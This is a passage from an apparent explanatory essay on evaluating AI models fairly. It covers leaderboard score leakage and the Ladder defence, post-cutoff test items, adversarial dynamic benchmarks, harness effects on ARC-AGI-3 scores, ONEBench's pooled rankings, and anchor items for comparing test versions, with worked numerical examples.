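Private tests are also hard to audit. OpenAI could find the faulty scoring in SWE-bench Verified because its engineers could read the hidden tests, which outsiders can't do when the items are secret. ARC Prize, the non-profit foundation behind ARC-AGI, has asked an independent academic panel to audit its testing. That is a sensible safeguard, especially since five AI developers sponsored the work on its newest test. Keeping items secret also doesn't make them harder, so a private test can still saturate.

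### How scores leak, and the Ladder

Participants can adapt to hidden items without ever seeing them, because each score reveals a little about the answers. Suppose a competition hides the answers to 4,000 yes-or-no questions and reports the score of every submission. Someone who knows nothing about the questions can do the following:

1. Submit many lists of random answers.
2. Keep the lists that score at least 50%.
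3. For each question, submit the answer that most of those lists give.

The remaining lists average about 50.6% correct, and the majority vote combines their small advantages. After 1,000 random lists, the combined list should score about 61% on the leaderboard but only 50% on other questions.

Blum and Hardt (2015) describe this attack in *The Ladder* and test it on a simulated leaderboard modeled on that of Kaggle, a company that hosts machine-learning competitions. The simulated leaderboard quickly became inaccurate. Rounding scores to five decimal places, as Kaggle did, gave no protection, because with 4,000 questions the attacker needs to know each score only to within about 1.6 percentage points.

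Their remedy, the Ladder, reports a new score only when a submission is clearly better than the participant's previous best. It uses error rates, so lower is better:

1. Choose a step size, such as 1 percentage point, and publish the first submission's error rate, rounded to the nearest step.
2. Measure the error rate of each later submission on the hidden items.
3. If it is lower than the last published figure by more than the step size, publish it, again rounded to the nearest step.
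4. Otherwise, publish the old figure again.

| Submission | Error rate on hidden items | Needed for a new figure | Published figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.3% | None | 20% |
| 2 | 19.8% | Below 19% | 20% |
| 3 | 18.6% | Below 19% | 19% |
| 4 | 18.2% | Below 18% | 19% |
| 5 | 17.4% | Below 18% | 17% |

Submissions 2 and 4 each did slightly better than the one before, but the participant never finds out. Of 1,000 random lists, only about seven would set a new record on average, even if any improvement counted, so an attacker learns from at most about seven lists instead of 500.

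On an ordinary leaderboard with 4,000 hidden answers, going from 100 submissions to 10,000 raises the attack's false gain from about 4 points to 31. Blum and Hardt proved that the Ladder's worst-case error grows only with the cube root of the logarithm of the number of submissions, so the same increase in submissions raises that error by at most about 26%. They also proved that no method can avoid error entirely.

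A good step size is hard to choose in advance, so Blum and Hardt also give a version that sets it automatically. This version counts a submission as better if it beats the previous best by more than one standard error of the item-by-item difference, much as in a paired test. They applied it to 1,785 real submissions from 200 teams in a Kaggle contest about photo quality. In the final top ten, only sixth and eighth place swapped. Little overfitting had occurred in that contest, so this result shows that the Ladder barely changes a ranking that was already sound. The evidence that it resists manipulation comes from the proofs and the simulated attack.

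The basic method assumes that each participant has one account. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) calculates that the number of hidden items needed for a given accuracy grows roughly in proportion to the number of accounts, so a participant with ten accounts makes about ten times as many items necessary. The Ladder also works only if the leaderboard's host does all the scoring. It can't stop a developer from privately testing 50 versions of a model on a public benchmark and reporting the best.

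### Fresh items

A model can't have memorised an item written after its training cutoff. LiveCodeBench uses this fact by collecting problems from programming contests and recording when each one appeared. Testers can then score a model only on problems from after its cutoff. They can also compare its scores on problems from before and after the cutoff, as in this invented example with two models.

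| Problems published | Model A (training data to March) | Model B (training data to September) |
|---|---|---|
| Before April | 70% | 72% |
| April to September | 60% | 71% |
| After September | 58% | 60% |

Model A's score falls by 10 points at its cutoff, while B's falls by only 1. Harder problems should have lowered both scores, so they probably explain about 1 point of A's drop, and exposure explains the other 9. B's score drops in the same way at its own cutoff in October. B appears to lead by 11 points on the problems from April to September, but it leads by only 2 on the problems that neither model could have seen.

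A comparison like this needs many problems. With 50 in each period, and treating the scores as independent, the 9-point effect would have a standard error of about 13 points. An effect of that size would need about 400 problems per period to be statistically significant. Contests don't produce problems that quickly, so testers have to choose between a small set of very recent problems and a larger set that includes older ones.

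The same trade-off affects rankings. If a benchmark adds 50 new items a month, two models that score around 80% must be about 16 points apart for one month's results to separate them. Pooling a year's items reduces the required gap to about 4.5 points, but by then models may have trained on the oldest ones.

New items may be too easy to separate the leading models, as LiveCodeBench and LiveBench have shown. They fix the problem of models being fitted to the tests, but they may not reduce the noise in the results, and may increase it if the new set is smaller.

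### Items written to defeat the current model

Testers can keep a benchmark difficult by collecting items that existing models fail. *Dynabench* (2021) describes a process in which people write such items, developers use them to build a better model, and people then look for the new model's mistakes. GPT-3 did barely better than chance on Adversarial NLI, an earlier dataset built over several rounds.

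In *A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks*, Shirali, Abebe and Hardt (2022) analyze mathematically whether this cycle keeps producing better models. They assume that a perfect model is possible in principle, that people can find all of a model's failures, and that developers can always get the error rate down to some limit ε on any mixture of items.

Suppose ε is 1%. The first model fails on at most 1% of all items, and those failures make up half of the next mixture. The second model fails on at most 1% of that mixture, and so on at most 2% of the first model's failures. The two models therefore fail together on at most 0.02% of all items. The third mixture has three equal parts, and by similar reasoning the other two pairs of models fail together on at most 0.03% and 0.06% of all items. A majority vote of the three models is wrong only where at least two of them fail, which is at most 0.11% of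 items. Three rounds thus reduce the error from order ε to order ε².

Further rounds may not help, because each one adds a part to the mixture and every part then counts for less. With 100 equal parts and an error limit of 1%, a model could completely fail a part that earlier models had learned and still meet the limit. Shirali and colleagues proved that, for any weighting of the rounds, the error can stay at or above ε²/8 indefinitely.

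This is a worst case, so they also simulated the process with small models on CIFAR-10 and on SNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another. They kept only examples that a reference model had labelled correctly, so a perfect score was possible, but the error still levelled off above zero on both datasets. This suggests the limit may not be only theoretical, though small models on two datasets can't show how often large ones would reach it.

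Wrong labels also cause trouble when people collect a model's failures. Suppose 500 of 10,000 yes-or-no items have random labels. Even an excellent model will disagree with about 250 of those labels. If it makes only 50 real mistakes on the other items, about 83% of the "failures" people collect are errors in the answer key. Shirali and colleagues proved a general version of this result, in which noisy items come to make up a substantial share of the benchmark.

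They also analysed a more elaborate design that runs the three-round process three times, each time adding the failures of the previous combined model, and then combines the three resulting models by vote. This reduces the error to the order of ε³ but takes nine rounds of collection. Adding another layer would take 27 rounds, which is hardly practical, since they knew of no real project that had run more than 20.

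These theorems concern whether models improve and don't establish that a ranking is fair. The main danger for rankings is that the items target one model. Suppose A and B each solve 80% of items and fail independently. If people collect only items that A fails, A scores 0% on the new test and B scores 80%, although they are equally good. Testers can reduce this bias by targeting several models, or by ranking only models that had no part in the collection. But even then the items are no longer a random sample of any stated kind of work, so a lead on them is weaker evidence of how often each model would succeed in ordinary use.

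### New kinds of task

A more ambitious remedy is to test models on a type of task that developers have not prepared for. Unlike new items in an old format, this addresses training on the test task. It can also give top scores room to rise again. In ARC Prize's *Results*, ten entries are tied at 98.5% on the original ARC-AGI, and the top five on ARC-AGI-2 are within 2 points of one another, about one standard error on 120 tasks.

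ARC-AGI-3 replaced static puzzles with turn-based games that come without instructions. A player must explore, work out the rules and the goal, and plan how to reach it. When ARC Prize (2026) launched the test in March, people scored 100% and the leading AI systems scored 0.26%. By September, GPT-6 Astra had scored 99.9%.

That score came from a harness called the Provider Adapter, which carries the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condenses long histories. The standard harness carries over only the notes the model writes. The table combines ARC Prize's scores with standard-harness figures from Faisal.

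| Model | ARC-AGI-3, standard harness | ARC-AGI-3, highest listed score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

Claude Fable 5.2 wins by 11 points with the standard harness, but GPT-6.2 Astra has the highest score overall, which it reached with the adapter. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the standard harness compares models through the same minimal interface, while the adapter shows what a model can do with the memory features its developer built for it. The adapter score is more relevant to someone who will use the model with those features.

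The harness affected scores more than the amount of reasoning did. GPT-6 Astra scored between 17.5% and 62.7% across six reasoning-effort settings in the standard setup, but never below 96.7% with the adapter. OpenAI had already complained about the standard setup in July. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 scored three times as high when it could retain its reasoning and condense its history. Even when the games are new and secret, the ranking can therefore depend on an arbitrary choice about how to run the models.

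A new kind of task can reveal differences between models that new items of the old kind would miss. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 83.9% on ARC-AGI-2, and Inkling 2 Small, a model from Thinking Machines, scored 81.7%. On ARC-AGI-3, Sonnet scored 72.4% and Inkling scored 2.6%. Different harnesses may account for some of that gap, since changing the harness moved Gemini 4 Argon's score by 48 points. Still, the two models would probably have scored close together again on a new batch of ARC-AGI-2 puzzles.

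GPT-6 Astra's result is good evidence that it can learn unfamiliar games efficiently. ARC Prize had about 500 members of the public play the games and calculated the median number of actions among those who completed each level. With the adapter, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median on 96% of levels. ARC Prize defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, which is close to Chollet's definition of intelligence.

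But it doesn't regard GPT-6 Astra as AGI, and it had said at the launch that saturating the test would not prove AGI. The test's games have fixed rules and definite goals, which much of the world lacks.

New tests also become familiar over time. Quanta Magazine observes that new benchmarks are now created and solved with "clockwork regularity", and scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose from 0.26% to 99.9% in just over five months. Anyone can play its public games, so developers can train future models on similar ones. If they do, a later model's high score will be weaker evidence that it can handle unfamiliar tasks. Faisal reports that the foundation plans to launch ARC-AGI-4, a test of inventing new ideas, in early 2027.

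### Tests drawn from a large pool

In *ONEBench to Test Them All*, Ghosh, Dziadzio and colleagues (2025) let users draw their own tests from a growing pool of items from many benchmarks, whereas the remedies discussed so far give everyone the same test. A biochemist could type "antibodies", and ONEBench would find matching items by their labels and meaning, then rank models on those items alone.

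Many results are missing from the pool because different benchmarks tested different models, and its scores use different measures. Ghosh and colleagues therefore use the results on each item to rank the models that attempted it. They combine these rankings with the Plackett–Luce model, which extends Bradley–Terry to more than two competitors. Each model has a strength, and its chance of coming first is its share of the total strength. If A, B and C have strengths of 4, 2 and 1, A comes first with probability 4/7. B then beats C for second place with probability 2/3, so the order A, B, C has probability 8/21, or about 38%. The method finds the strengths that make the observed rankings most likely.

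Ghosh and colleagues compared the resulting order with the order by mean score on four existing leaderboards, including HELM. The two agreed closely even with up to 95% of the results missing, so testing could require only about a twentieth of the results. However, this agreement doesn't show that either order is right, and they acknowledge that mean scores are an imperfect standard. The method may also work less well when results are missing because developers left out unflattering ones.

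ONEBench helps most with carry-over, because users can match the test to their own work. It can't test anything outside its pool of items. Those items come from existing benchmarks, so models may have trained on them unless someone filters out the compromised ones. A narrow query can return few items, which makes the results noisy again. Because the method uses only rankings, it keeps some of the problems of win rates. For example, Ghosh and colleagues note that it can contradict a pairwise majority.

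### Comparing scores from different dates

When a test changes, its old and new scores are no longer directly comparable. A model that scored 70% in spring may be better or worse than one that scored 70% in autumn, depending on which version was harder. Exam boards have the same problem when students take different exams in different years. One solution is to include some of the same questions, known as anchor items, in both versions.

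Suppose a spring test and an autumn test share 20 anchor items. Model A took only the spring test and model B only the autumn test.

| Model | Anchor items | Other items |
|---|---|---|
| A (spring) | 60% | 70% |
| B (autumn) | 75% | 70% |

B beat A on the anchors but only matched it on the rest, so the other autumn items must be harder. We can estimate how much harder with the formula behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, assuming all items have a slope of 1 and setting the anchors' difficulty to 0.

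1. A's 60% on the anchors gives it a capability of 0.41, and B's 75% gives it 1.10.
2. A scored 70% on the other spring items, so their difficulty is −0.44. B's 70% puts the other autumn items at 0.25.
3. On the other spring items, B should therefore score 1 / (1 + e^(−(1.10 + 0.44))), or about 82%.

The equal scores of 70% hid a 12-point difference. But that calculation depends on 20 anchor items, and with so few, a 15-point gap is only about one standard error. It would take about 73 anchors to make that gap statistically significant.

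Anchors also have to stay in use, which gives them more time to leak. If B had trained on them, its anchor score would be too high, the new items would look harder than they are, and the adjustment would raise B's score too much. Testers can watch for anchors that suddenly become easier than the items around them, and retire a few anchors at a time.

Testers can instead run last spring's models on the autumn items, which those models can't have seen. They can then use the models' scores on both tests to link the two, as Epoch AI's index links benchmarks. ONEBench includes a reference model for a similar purpose. The method works only while the old models remain available and unchanged.

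Running every model on the newest items gives the cleanest comparison, but this can be expensive. A single run of GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3's semi-private games cost about $17,000 to $50,000, depending on the settings.

### Fresh problems in the same subject

Suppose a company writes 500 new mathematics problems every month and keeps them secret until the test. Experts confirm that the sets are equally hard. Model A beats model B every month for a year, and the company announces that A is more capable in general.

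Leaked test items can't reasonably explain model A's wins, and luck is an unlikely explanation across 6,000 problems, but A may still be the worse model for most work.

| Kind of work | Share of the work | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 10% | 90% | 80% |
| Everything else | 90% | 50% | 60% |
| Weighted average | 100% | 54% | 62% |

Each monthly test is a new sample of the same type of mathematics problem. A has won all 12 so far, so Laplace's rule puts its chance of winning next month's test at 13/14, or about 93%. That estimate doesn't apply to other kinds of work.

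The common factor does make the mathematics results relevant to other work. Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.68 between different kinds of benchmark. If scores are normally distributed, two benchmarks with that correlation put about 75% of pairs of models in the same order. The company's tests are therefore some evidence for its announcement, though a thirteenth month of mathematics tests would add almost no more. The evidence is weaker if A and B are both among the leading models.

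The company would learn more by spreading its effort over more kinds of work. Suppose two models both score around 70%, and the true gap between them varies across kinds of work with a standard deviation of 10 points. The table shows how precisely different tests would estimate the average gap over all kinds of work if the company chose the kinds at random.

| Test | Standard error of the estimated average gap |
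|---|---|
| 500 problems of one kind | 10.4 points |
| 6,000 problems of one kind | 10.0 points |
| 50 problems of each of ten kinds | 4.3 points |

Using twelve times as many problems of the same kind barely improves the estimate, but spreading the original 500 across ten kinds cuts its error by more than half.
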